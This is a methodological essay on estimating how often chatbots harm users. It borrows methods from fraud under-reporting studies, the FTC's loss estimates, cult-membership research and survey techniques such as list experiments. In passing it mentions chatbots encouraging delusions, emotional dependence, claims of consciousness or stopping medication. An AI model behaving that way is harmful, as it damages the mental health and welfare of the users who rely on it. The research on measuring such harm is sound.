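|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | $40–$90 | 0.35 |
| Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | $30–$40 | 0.70 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| Computer security | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Payday loan applications | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| Business opportunity | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600–$8,000 | 28.8 |
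| Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| Business opportunity | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

This design measures the detection fraction directly, because the researcher divides the recorded cases by all the known cases and doesn't have to guess how many people drop out at each step. The fraction doesn't show which step loses the most people, but it is enough to estimate the total from a count of recorded cases.

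Raval's highest complaint rate is about 400 times the lowest. At the highest rate, 100 complaints would represent about 700 victims, and at the lowest, nearly 290,000. People complain more when they lose more, but that explains only part of the difference. The two business-opportunity schemes caused similar average losses, yet victims of one complained five times as often as victims of the other.

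Even these low rates may overstate how often fraud victims in general complain. Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints, so a company whose victims kept quiet would not have qualified. He also divided the number of complaints by the number of victims without matching names, so some complaints may have come from people who never paid the company anything.

Some groups of victims also complain less than others. Relative to the number of victims, complaints fell by 61% as the share of Black residents in an area rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. Raval thinks lower social trust is a more likely explanation than people not knowing where to complain. The gap appeared whether victims had lost tens of dollars or thousands, and those who had lost thousands had a good reason to find out where to complain. Heavily Black areas had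 only slightly more complaints than areas with few Black residents, but after adjusting for who complains, Raval estimated that they had more than three times as much fraud. A count of chatbot reports could miss a difference that large in harm between, say, teenagers and pensioners.

### How the FTC scales up reported losses

The FTC uses Raval's rates to estimate how much fraud costs people aged 60 and over. Its latest report to Congress came out in October 2026. Older people reported about $3 billion in losses for 2025, and the FTC estimates that the true figure is between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*).

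The previous edition, from December 2025, shows how the FTC calculated the same two estimates for 2024. It averaged Raval's rates for the six cases with average losses under $1,000, which gave 2.0%, and for the three cases with larger losses, which gave 6.7%. It then assumed that Consumer Sentinel contained the same percentages of all money lost. People of all ages had reported $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones:

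*$154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion*

*$12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 = about $188 billion*

These add up to the FTC's high estimate of $195.9 billion, apart from rounding. Giving one's age on a complaint is optional, so to estimate older people's share, the FTC assumed that people who left out their age had the same mix of ages as those who gave it and had lost similar amounts. That put older people's losses at $81.5 billion.

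For the low estimate, the FTC changed one assumption. It supposed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it.

| Loss per person | Reported in 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.154 billion | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | $0.791 billion | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
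| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (100% reported) |
| Total, all ages | $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |
| Total, aged 60 and over | | $81.5 billion | $10.1 billion |

The whole gap between the estimates comes from losses of $10,000 or more. Only 13% of the people who reported losing money had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the reported losses. None of Raval's cases had an average loss that high, so the FTC has no measured reporting rate for most of the money lost. The total for older adults would be about $15 billion if people reported half of these large losses, and about $30 billion if they reported a fifth.

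More complaints don't solve this problem. The FTC received more reports in 2025 than in 2024, but the high estimate rose from eight times the low one to nine times. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the number of older people who reported losing at least $100,000 as 6,769, up from 1,136 in 2020. They were 6% of older victims but accounted for 70% of the money reported lost. Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026) quotes the FTC's concession that under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

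The FTC's two estimates differ ninefold, but even that range leaves out some of the uncertainty, because both use the same 2.0% complaint rate. That rate is a plain average of six cases. Fewer than 0.8% of victims complained in five of them, while 10.9% did in the sixth, a money-transfer case with only 2,641 victims. Without that case, the average falls to 0.26%, and the $154 million in small losses would represent about $60 billion instead of $7.7 billion.

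The high estimate could be too high for two other reasons. Raval measured the share of victims who complain, but the FTC applies that share to dollars lost. If the people who lose most are also the most likely to complain, complaints cover a larger share of the losses than of the victims. Reporting may also have become more common since Raval collected his cases. The FTC cites two economists who found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports, with the largest increase among older people.

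Still, the FTC was right to publish the range. The FTC states the reporting rates it assumed for each end, so anyone who thinks a 100% reporting rate is absurd for large losses can substitute another rate and recalculate.

### Interviewing people known to be victims

Researchers can also use a list of known victims to test a survey. They interview people on the list and count how many mention the fraud. Survey methodologists call this a reverse record check.

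The AARP Foundation published a study of this kind in 2011. Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011) reports that the foundation surveyed 723 confirmed victims from law enforcement lists and 1,509 members of the general population. The confirmed victims included victims of investment cons, fraudulent business opportunities and lottery scams. AARP says it also asked about sales situations, persuasion tactics and major life events to find out how victims differ from other people.

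Among known fraud victims, 56% of those under 55 acknowledged the fraud, compared with 37% of those over 55. Of the older victims, 25% had reported it to an authority.

These figures show how a survey can get a comparison wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 young people and 100 of every 1,000 older people have been defrauded. At AARP's rates, 56 of the younger victims and 37 of the older ones would admit it. A researcher who took the answers at face value would conclude that fraud was about one and a half times as common among the young.

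Anderson, by contrast, found no significant link between a victim's age and the likelihood of complaining. The two findings are compatible because Anderson could study only people who had told an interviewer about the fraud, whereas AARP also knew about those who hadn't. Older victims may be less willing to admit a fraud to an interviewer, but those who do admit it may be no less likely to have complained.

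The 2011 figures don't show why people failed to mention the fraud. Some may have been ashamed, and others may have forgotten it or still expected their investment to pay off. After a 2022 study of fraud victims, AARP concluded that Americans fall for scams more often than they realise. If so, a promise of confidentiality would prompt only some victims to disclose the fraud.

If the list of known victims comes from complaints, everyone on it has already admitted the fraud once, so the survey will seem better at identifying victims than it is. That was probably not the main problem here, since only a quarter of the older victims said they had gone to an authority. Investigators may have found many of the others in the fraudsters' own records. But those victims had still encountered schemes that were large or careless enough for the police to find. Using their responses to estimate the total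 number of victims assumes that other victims would be just as willing to admit the fraud.

### How a survey's framing changes the answer

People's willingness to admit they were defrauded also depends on the rest of the questionnaire. In *How Does Survey Context Impact Self-reported Fraud Victimization?*, Beals, Carr and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,000 American adults to one of three versions of a survey. All three included the same questions about fraud, but one presented the subject as crime, one as experiences of buying things, and one dealt only with fraud.

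People who got the crime version of the survey reported significantly less fraud. *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014), an earlier summary of the experiment, adds that the consumer version made no difference compared with the fraud-only version. The crime version reduced disclosure especially among women and older people.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the three groups should have experienced about the same amount of fraud, and the difference must come from the questionnaire. Beals writes that the mechanism is unknown. Perhaps people in a survey about crime think of burglaries and muggings and don't think a bad investment counts. They may also dislike thinking of themselves as crime victims.

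The experiment can't show which version was most accurate, because nobody knew how many of the 3,000 had been defrauded. When the subject is embarrassing, more admissions usually suggest more truthful answers, but some of the extra ones could describe bad purchases that weren't fraud. Researchers could test the three versions on people from a list like AARP's to see which finds the most real victims, and on people with no history of fraud to see which produces the most false reports.

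### What chatbot researchers could copy

A survey about chatbots should ask about specific events and leave out the word "harm". In May 2025, Allan Brooks would presumably have answered no if asked whether ChatGPT was harming him. But he might well have said yes, with some pride, if asked whether he had contacted a government about a discovery made with a chatbot. James could have reported buying equipment for a chatbot without seeing anything wrong with the purchase. A survey would still need questions like these even if it used techniques that hide each person's answer.

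Many healthy people will say yes to some specific questions. For example, a mathematician may have good reason to write to a government about encryption. The researcher then has to apply a case definition to the answers, but can at least use the same one for everybody. The experiment by Beals and colleagues is also worth repeating with questions about chatbots. Researchers could put identical questions in surveys on mental health, technology and daily life, and see whether fewer people answer yes in the mental health survey.

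Next, researchers could test the questions on known cases. The Human Line Project's members are the easiest to find but a poor choice, since they have already decided that a chatbot harmed them. Hospital patients would be better, because a clinician can record a case that the patient doesn't recognise. Vanderbilt found only 28, so several hospitals would have to pool theirs, and the patients would have to agree to take part. Those who still believe the delusion may be the least likely to agree.

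Suppose that 50 such patients fill in the survey and 30 give answers that meet the case definition. The survey's sensitivity is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. If 1% of chatbot users in a general sample also meet the definition, dividing by 0.6 suggests a true rate of about 1.7%. That assumes no false alarms, however. The usual correction is:

*true share = (share who meet the definition − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)*

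If the survey wrongly counts 0.5% of unaffected users as affected, the estimate falls to 0.8%. The researchers would therefore need to test the survey on both the patients and a large group of people whom clinicians had interviewed and found to be well.

The result should be a range, preferably a separate one for each kind of harm. As an invented example, suppose there are 200 reports of hospital admissions and 200 of emotional dependence, and the detection fraction is between 5% and 50% for admissions and between 0.05% and 5% for dependence. The reports would then represent 400 to 4,000 admissions and 4,000 to 400,000 cases of dependence. A single total of 4,400 to 404,000 would hide that nearly all the uncertainty is about dependence. The FTC's table similarly shows that better data on small losses would do little to close the gap between its two estimates.

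### Where the comparison fails

Raval could find silent fraud victims because they had paid a company that kept a list of its customers. A chatbot company also has a customer list, but most of the people on it have not been harmed. The FTC can treat everyone who paid for a worthless business opportunity as a victim because the product itself was the fraud. The same chatbot, however, may help one person write a CV and encourage another to stop taking medication, so somebody has to judge each case separately. For the same reason, nobody can calculate a detection fraction for the complaints the FTC has received about ChatGPT.

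Money also provides a common unit. The FTC can sort losses into brackets, apply a different reporting rate to each and add up the results. Divorce, lost sleep and lost friendships have no common unit, so nobody can add them up in the same way. Some people harmed by chatbots lose money too, but few of the accounts that the Human Line Project collected mentioned financial losses.

Fraud also has a wrongdoer, so a victim who realises that the caller was an impostor knows whom to blame and may be able to ask a bank for the money back. A woman who has gradually replaced her friends with a companion app may have no such moment of realisation. The app did what its maker advertised, and she may have enjoyed it. About 12% of fraud victims in Anderson's surveys complained to a bank, but she has no disputed payment to complain about.

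For these reasons, fraud reporting rates are a poor guide to how often people report harm from chatbots. People are probably less likely to report emotional dependence than even a small fraud. The reporting rate could be higher for delusions that end in hospital, since hospitals keep records.

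## What cult research learned from former members

A woman who comes to prefer her companion app to her friends may resemble a religious convert more than a fraud victim. Converts to a demanding group also give up friends, and sometimes a career, for something they value, to the horror of their relatives. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists and sociologists argued about whether such groups harmed the people who joined, and much of the argument was about whose account to believe.

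Researchers studied the Unification Church more than any other group. Its members, whom the press called Moonies, believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. Critics call groups like this cults. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) explains that her colleagues prefer "new religious movement", because "cult" conveys little beyond the speaker's disapproval.

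Former members had to tell their stories to a public that disapproved of cults, and that disapproval grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a survey in Washington, DC, two months later that asked about a nonexistent cult. One in ten people said they had heard of it, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it.

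### Members, leavers and people on no list

Current members mostly say they are fine. Ungerleider and Wellisch interviewed and tested 50 current and former members of various groups and found no mental illness in the legal sense (*Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, 1979). But all 50 had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, in which parents paid someone to kidnap their adult child and hold them until they renounced the group. The researchers offered to give the test results to a court if necessary, so a member who feared being kidnapped had a strong reason to look sane. Current members also scored higher than former ones on a scale that detects attempts to make a good impression.

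Doctrine can have the same effect. Word of Life, a Swedish group, taught that "You get what you say", so a member who admitted to feeling ill would expect to feel worse. A depression questionnaire is of little use with people who believe that.

Former members are freer to talk, but few of them meet a researcher. Barker estimated in 1986 that the Unification Church had never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more may have passed through it during the 1970s. If so, at least 20,000 had left. One of the largest surveys of former members, by the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, eventually reached 426 people, 44% of them from the Unification Church. That is fewer than 200 people, or less than 1% of those who had left, and nobody had a list of the others.

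### Two readings of the same testimony

Clinicians who treated former members thought harm became visible only after people left. Singer's *Coming Out of the Cults* (1979) explains that the group supplies friends, a daily timetable and a meaning for life, and discourages doubt, so a member has little occasion to notice that anything is wrong. Once outside, some people could not decide whether to cook or make the bed. One man, Ira, who had a master's degree in business, took a factory job "until I get my head together". Weeks after leaving, he would still go blank and hear the leader telling him he would come back, an experience former members called "floating".

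Singer, a psychologist, based her findings on discussion groups that about 100 people attended over two years, and on interviews with nearly 300 current and former cult members. She accepted that leaving the army is also hard, and that some people had been troubled before they joined. But she thought the floating, severe indecision and suggestibility came from hours of chanting, lectures and meditation acting on especially susceptible people. Almost all her informants said they needed six to 18 months to get their lives working again.

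Conway and Siegelman's first results covered 400 former members. About half reported floating, 40% nightmares and 21% suicidal or self-destructive tendencies. Michael Langone, a psychologist who worked with families and former members, later surveyed 308 people from 101 groups. Of those surveyed, 83% reported anxiety and 67% depression, and 44% called the experience very harmful.

Sociologists objected to how these former members had come to the clinicians' attention. About three quarters of the people in Singer's discussion groups had left their cults under a conservatorship, a court order that gave their family temporary control over them. Most had met deprogrammers while leaving. Singer herself reported that these meetings included young former members who described the after-effects to expect. She therefore had no way to tell whether people who later reported those after-effects had noticed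 them on their own or had learned to look for them.

Barker complained in 1986 that people who believed in brainwashing had rarely studied current members and relied on former ones, especially those who had gone through deprogramming. People who had left voluntarily were considerably less critical of the groups. Stuart Wright, another sociologist, interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three well-known groups. When asked how they felt about having been members, 67% chose "wiser for the experience", 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed, and 7% were angry. But Wright had advertised for participants at universities, where he was likely to find people who had resumed their studies. A few of those who chose "wiser" also thought the whole experience had been a mistake.

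David Bromley raised a more general objection with the reporter of *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*. He asked how groups with very different origins and leaders could all have discovered the same psychological technique at almost the same moment.

Barker saw how an audience can push testimony in one direction. At a meeting of FAIR, a British organisation for worried relatives, four former members said that they had joined because they liked the ideas and the people, and had left because they became disillusioned or wanted to move on. The audience pressed them to say how the groups had brainwashed them. When the chair asked whether the four had anything helpful to tell relatives, a woman shouted that she didn't want to hear it, and others agreed. A former member who depended on those people for company would soon have learned to say that they had been brainwashed.

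The sociologists had their own loyalties. The Unification Church paid for academic conferences, and Barker defended colleagues who attended them. She also admitted in 1995 that researchers became less inclined to publish true accusations against a group the more they felt it was suffering from false ones.

### Following everyone who went to a workshop

Barker's best-known study avoided most of these problems because she began with people who had not yet joined anything. During 1979, more than 1,000 people agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area. Parents at the time were hearing that the Church's methods were almost irresistible and that their effects could not be undone. Barker recorded what happened to everyone who came.

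Ninety per cent of the original group did not join. Most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, and fewer than 4% of the group were still members in 1981. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got similar results from 104 people at American workshops.

After long negotiation, Barker had also obtained the Church's membership list, so she could pick people at random for interviews, which usually lasted eight hours or more. BRIN, a catalogue of British religious statistics, lists questionnaires from 224 members and 217 workshop attenders, and data on 1,621 workshop applicants. She could therefore compare people who joined with people who attended the same weekend workshop but did not join.

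For every 1,000 people at the workshops, about 100 joined the Church, and fewer than 40 of those were still members after two years. A researcher who visited the Church in 1981 would have met those who stayed, and a support group might have heard from a few of the more than 60 who left. Barker also asked about the roughly 900 who did not join, whom both would have missed.

Critics of the Church took the same figures as evidence for their side. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to commit themselves, and that those people then returned to their families and jobs. By that standard, keeping almost 4% as members two years after a workshop is remarkable. The two arguments are compatible, because a method that fails with 90% of people is not irresistible but can still be unusually effective.

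The study measured joining, not harm. Someone who left after 18 months might have been badly hurt, and someone who stayed might have been content. Barker's figures also start with people curious enough to spend days at a workshop, so they don't show how often the Church recruited people its members approached in the street. The Spectator's 1984 review of Barker's book reported that 18% of American Moonies only realised after joining that it was Moon's church.

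### Comparing former members by how they left

Trudy Solomon surveyed former Moonies and concluded in 1981 that contact with anti-cult organisations shaped how former members saw their past, whether they had sought out that contact or their parents had forced it on them. James Lewis repeated the comparison with 154 former members of several controversial groups. *Post-Involvement Attitudes* (Lewis, 2014) reports that this early work found a high correlation between exposure to a group's opponents and hostile, stereotyped views of the group.

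People easily pick up attitudes from others, but symptoms such as nightmares are presumably harder to pick up. In *The cult withdrawal syndrome*, Lewis and Bromley (1987) therefore asked 154 former members about the same seven symptoms that Conway and Siegelman had used.

| How they left | People | Reported at least one symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Walked away without counselling | 89 | 27% |
| Had voluntary exit counselling | 29 | 76% |
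| Went through deprogramming | 36 | 89% |

Chance can't explain a gap that large. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 37% for those who walked away and 75% to 96% for those who were deprogrammed. The overall figure for former members therefore depends heavily on how the people in the sample left. It is about 51% in Lewis and Bromley's sample. If 70% had been deprogrammed, as in Conway and Siegelman's survey, and the rest had walked away, it would be about 70%. If only 5% had been deprogrammed, it would be 30%.

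The individual symptoms fit this less well. Floating was much rarer in Lewis and Bromley's sample than in Conway and Siegelman's (28.6% against 52%), and so were nightmares (25.3% against 40%). But memory loss, violent outbursts and hallucinations or delusions were slightly more common.

Langone's survey also suggests that deprogramming alone does not explain floating. Only 13% of the former members he surveyed had been deprogrammed, and 60% had left without any outside intervention, yet 55% reported floating. Like Conway and Siegelman, he found people by asking former members to pass the survey on to others. In an overview for ICSA, an association that studies cults and helps former members, he warns that samples can be skewed because people tend to know others like themselves, clinics see the most distressed, and a group's leaders may choose members who make it look good.

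Conway and Siegelman had found fewer problems among people who had been deprogrammed, the reverse of Lewis and Bromley's result. The way people entered the two samples might explain the difference. Parents could bring a son into the critics' network whether or not he was distressed, but someone who had walked away would probably look for that network only if they were struggling.

Lewis and Bromley could not rule out several explanations for the results in their table. Parents may have been more willing to hire a deprogrammer when their child seemed to be doing badly, and people who chose counselling presumably felt they needed it. A kidnapping could also cause nightmares by itself. They found that symptoms were generally unrelated to how long someone had been a member. This is some evidence against the group being the cause, since longer exposure should do more damage, but the people who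 suffered most may have left early.

Aronoff and Lynn (1996) gave psychological tests to 45 former cult members in treatment and to 58 students asked to pretend to be such patients. The students reported more symptoms than the real patients on most of the measures, so the patients were not simply acting out the popular picture of a cult victim. The former members were still more depressed than a second group of students who answered as themselves. This doesn't show that a cult had made them depressed, because people in treatment usually have psychological problems whether or not they were in a cult.

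Galanter (1983), in *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, studied 66 people who had left an average of 3.8 years earlier. Thirty-six per cent had had serious emotional problems after leaving, although they seemed settled by the time of the study. In an earlier survey by Galanter and colleagues, which Singer quotes, 39% of one group's current members recalled serious emotional problems before they converted. The figures suggest that much of the distress predated membership, though converts' tendency to describe their old lives as miserable weakens the comparison.

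### Did they seek help because of harm, or learn to see harm?

Clinicians had two answers to Solomon. The first was that former members who remember a group fondly have no reason to contact its critics, so those who do will be the ones it hurt. The second was that critics may help former members recognise something that really happened to them. A survey taken years later cannot distinguish either possibility from the sociologists' explanation, as an invented example shows.

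Suppose that 60 people have left a group, that it harmed 20 of them, and that 12 later join a support organisation.

| | Harmed people seek help | Help changes the story |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins the organisation | 10 harmed, 2 unharmed | 4 harmed, 8 unharmed |
| Describe harm on the day they leave | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Describe harm three years later | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

In the second column, six unharmed people have changed their minds after joining. In both cases, a researcher who arrives three years later hears about harm from 83% of the organisation's members, although only 33% of everyone who left was harmed. Interviewing people on the day they left would have distinguished the two cases.

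It would not have settled whether the six were right to change their minds. If the clinicians are correct that harm becomes visible only later, some of the six were harmed from the start and took time to see it. To find out, a researcher needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's present opinion, such as a dated letter, a job record or a relative's account from the time.

### Copying the better designs

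A chatbot version of Barker's study would enrol people when they first signed up for a companion app and stay in touch with all of them, including those who deleted it after a week. It would need many more people than Barker's 1,000 or so, which were enough because one in ten joined the Church. If one user in 1,000 developed a delusion, a study of 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of finding no cases, and it would take about 100,000 users to expect 100 cases. Emotional dependence is probably more common, so a smaller study might be enough to measure it. Researchers could also recruit more heavy users than a random sample would include, as long as they corrected for this when calculating the overall rate.

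Barker's main criticism of her own field was that so few studies had a comparison group. Langone and colleagues later compared former members of the Boston Church of Christ with former Catholics and with graduates of an ordinary student ministry, and found that the former Boston members were more distressed. Researchers could similarly compare people who have given up a companion app with people who have given up an online game or recently ended a relationship with a person.

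Any study of people who say a chatbot harmed them should also record how participants heard of the study and whom they had talked to before giving their account. The accounts from the Human Line Project, for instance, came through a group with a view about what chatbots do. Press coverage matters too, since James and Chad Nicholls both reinterpreted their experiences after seeing Allan Brooks in the news. Both may well have been right, but a researcher who recorded only that they had recovered without professional help would miss where their explanation came from.

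The timing of an interview also makes a large difference to what former members report. In later work by Wright, 40% of people who left voluntarily had some trouble adjusting in their first year, but 89% had settled back into society within two years. Barker noted that people's accounts of joining and leaving also become more selective over time. Researchers should therefore interview people within weeks after they give up a chatbot and again a year or two later, and should keep the first answers even if the person later disowns them.

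### Where a chatbot differs

A chatbot user has no guru to obey and no fellow members who would notice their doubts. People who leave a cult often lose all their friends at once, which Singer's informants found very hard. Someone who stops using a chatbot may lose only the chatbot, which should make leaving easier. But it is difficult to say when a user has left, because they can return within seconds.

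The lack of other members is a problem for researchers too. Barker lived in Unification Church centres for days or weeks at a time and could ask several people about the same lecture, but nobody else was present when Brooks talked to ChatGPT about encryption.

Bromley's objection is weaker for chatbots. He doubted that many unconnected groups could have found the same technique, but millions of people use the same few chatbots, so strangers such as Nicholls and Brooks could have similar experiences without learning a story from each other. Press coverage can still make accounts more alike than the experiences were, so accounts that people wrote before reading any coverage are especially valuable.

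Chatbot users often have an account written at the time, in their chat logs, without having meant to write one. Nobody kept a transcript of what the leader said to Ira, so he and the group could have disagreed about it with no way to settle the matter. If a chatbot user has not deleted the log, a researcher can check whether the chatbot claimed to be conscious, and whether the user sounded frightened in March or only began to describe March as frightening after joining a support group in June.

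Even a complete chat log would not fully settle the dispute over former members' accounts. Suppose a woman now says her companion app took over her life, but her messages from the time say she has never been happier. A sociologist could take the messages as evidence that she has since revised her account of the past, while Singer would have expected such messages from someone still under the app's influence.

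## Asking users directly and asking about their friends

A survey can include people who have never seen a psychiatrist, joined a support group or complained to an agency. It can also count people who say nothing is wrong, which helps researchers estimate the proportion of people harmed.

### Delusion-like experiences among young adults

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them $4 each. After they excluded people who failed an attention check or left too many questions blank, 952 remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

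The researchers measured the risk of psychosis with the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire. It has 21 questions about unusual experiences that can precede psychosis, and respondents rate how much each experience they have had distressed them. A distress score of 20 or more put a participant in the elevated-risk group, which contained 241 of the 846 AI users. Such a score means that a clinician who examined the person would be more likely to find them at risk, but it isn't a diagnosis.

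People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but those who had tried it used it more. Of these elevated-risk users, 22.0% used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group, and 46.5% regarded AI as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of the low-risk group.

Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, and counted everyone who agreed or strongly agreed with each.

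| Statement (shortened) | Elevated risk (241 people) | Low risk (605 people) | All AI users (846 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 19.3% |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| AI tells me things that only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| AI has shown me how others try to control my actions | 25.3% | 6.1% | 11.6% |
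| I have discovered secret truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% | 7.1% |

People at elevated risk agreed with each of the 16 statements between two and about five times as often as others. But the percentages can't be rates of delusion, because that would mean one young AI user in seven was deluded about being special. The first statement in the table is a political opinion that plenty of healthy people hold. Someone whose essay ChatGPT had praised might agree with the second. The statements also don't cover how firmly people held these beliefs or what they did about them.

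Some people also click through online surveys without reading. The attention checks removed 4.4% of the original sample, but a few careless participants presumably passed. Their answers make little difference to a comparison between 17.0% and 3.1%, but they would make an estimate of something rare unreliable. If one user in 1,000 had a delusion and 2% of the others agreed with a statement by accident, false reports would outnumber true ones by about 20 to 1.

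Buck and Maheux questioned everyone once, so they can't tell whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. A 20-year-old with strange experiences might turn to ChatGPT for an explanation. ChatGPT might also encourage such experiences, or loneliness might lead to both the experiences and the heavy use. The two questionnaires also overlap. Someone who tends to think that others are controlling them will probably say so on both, which would produce a correlation even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

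Questioning the same people repeatedly would help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) measured dependence on AI in three waves, so it could check whether people who were lonely at the start became more dependent later. This works only for things that are measured early enough, and the study asked about problematic use and social connectedness only in the last wave.

### What people leave out about their own AI use

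People don't even reliably report how much they use AI. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 university students for *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in 2026. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Imas said on the Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that students typically thought others used it four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero to one day.

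The students are each other's peers, so the two figures should roughly match if everyone answers accurately. When the researchers asked undergraduates to explain the gap, the students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. But students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as the public broadcaster KQED points out. The true figure could be anywhere between 60% and 90%, or even outside that range.

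Stored conversations provide a better check. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters to rank their uses of it. They then uploaded their chat histories, and a language model sorted 140,834 messages into the same categories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the chatbot to make a decision for them came fourth in their own rankings but first in their messages.

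Shame may explain part of this, but 35 of the 52 said the results surprised them, so it seems many had not known. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. If they had taken a survey about dependence a week earlier, some of them might have said they were content with their use.

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap among 1,131 users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Among the 237 who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. The paper also gives 47.8% for people who had not named companionship as their main reason, and both figures can be right only if most of those who shared chats had named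 companionship. One such conversation is an easy threshold to meet, since people shared about 20 each on average and some were role-play. Still, a researcher studying companionship who interviewed only the 11.8% would miss most of it.

### Hiding the answer from the researcher

Survey researchers have two established ways to ask an embarrassing question without learning any individual's answer.

One is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a common version, each person rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Those who roll a one must say yes and those who roll a six must say no, whatever the truth is. Everyone else answers honestly. A yes therefore reveals little about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows how often dice land on each number and can work backwards:

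*true share = (share who say yes − 1/6) ÷ 2/3*

Suppose the question is whether people have tried to spend less time with a chatbot and failed, and 300 of 1,000 say yes. About 167 of them will have said yes because of their die roll. The other 133 come from the roughly 667 people who answered honestly, which puts the true share at about 20%.

The die adds noise, which raises the margin of error to about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question to the same number of people. People also have to trust the procedure, and someone with nothing to confess may refuse to say yes when the die requires it.

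The other method is the list experiment. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used one to study cheating at a Vietnamese university. One group of students saw four harmless statements, such as having had a top mark in some subject, and reported only how many were true of them. Another group saw the same four plus a fifth, that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The first group averaged 1.821 true statements and the second 2.058. Because the researchers had assigned students at random, they could attribute the difference of 0.237 to the fifth statement and estimate that 23.7% had cheated. When they asked the first group directly, 9.6% admitted it.

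Anyone who answers "five" to a list of five statements reveals that the sensitive one applies to them. Researchers therefore try to include one statement that most people will accept and another that most will reject.

List experiments need large samples because most of the variation in the answers comes from the harmless statements. In the Vietnamese study, individual counts had a standard deviation of about 1. With 1,000 people in each group and the same standard deviation:

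*margin of error = 1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.088, or about 9 percentage points*

If the experiment suggested that 20% of users were emotionally dependent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. That could still be useful if, for instance, only 5% admitted it when asked directly. For a delusion that affects one user in 1,000, the experiment is useless, because the margin of error is nearly 90 times the rate. Cutting the margin to half the rate, or 0.05 percentage points, would take about 30 million people in each group. A direct question would need about 15,000 people in total to achieve the same margin, if they all told the truth.

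Nguyen and Goto had fewer than 500 students in each group, so the 95% confidence interval for their 23.7% estimate runs from about 10% to 37%. Splitting the sample further produced an impossible estimate that about −10% of female students in the first two years had cheated.

A larger and more recent experiment found little sign of concealment. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 2,500 people on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete one of the site's studies. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes, and the list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%. The list estimate had a margin of error of about 4.5 points, kept down partly by having each person answer two lists, so the difference could easily be chance.

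Sehgal and colleagues also matched the ChatGPT histories of a different group, 408 weekly users, against the times when they were working on Prolific studies. By this measure, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help at least once. About 63% of the survey's participants used ChatGPT weekly, so if those people behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes.

The two groups differed in other ways, such as nationality, but forgetting probably explains much of the difference. The 408 had averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of all submissions. Someone who asked it about two questionnaires in three years may have forgotten doing so.

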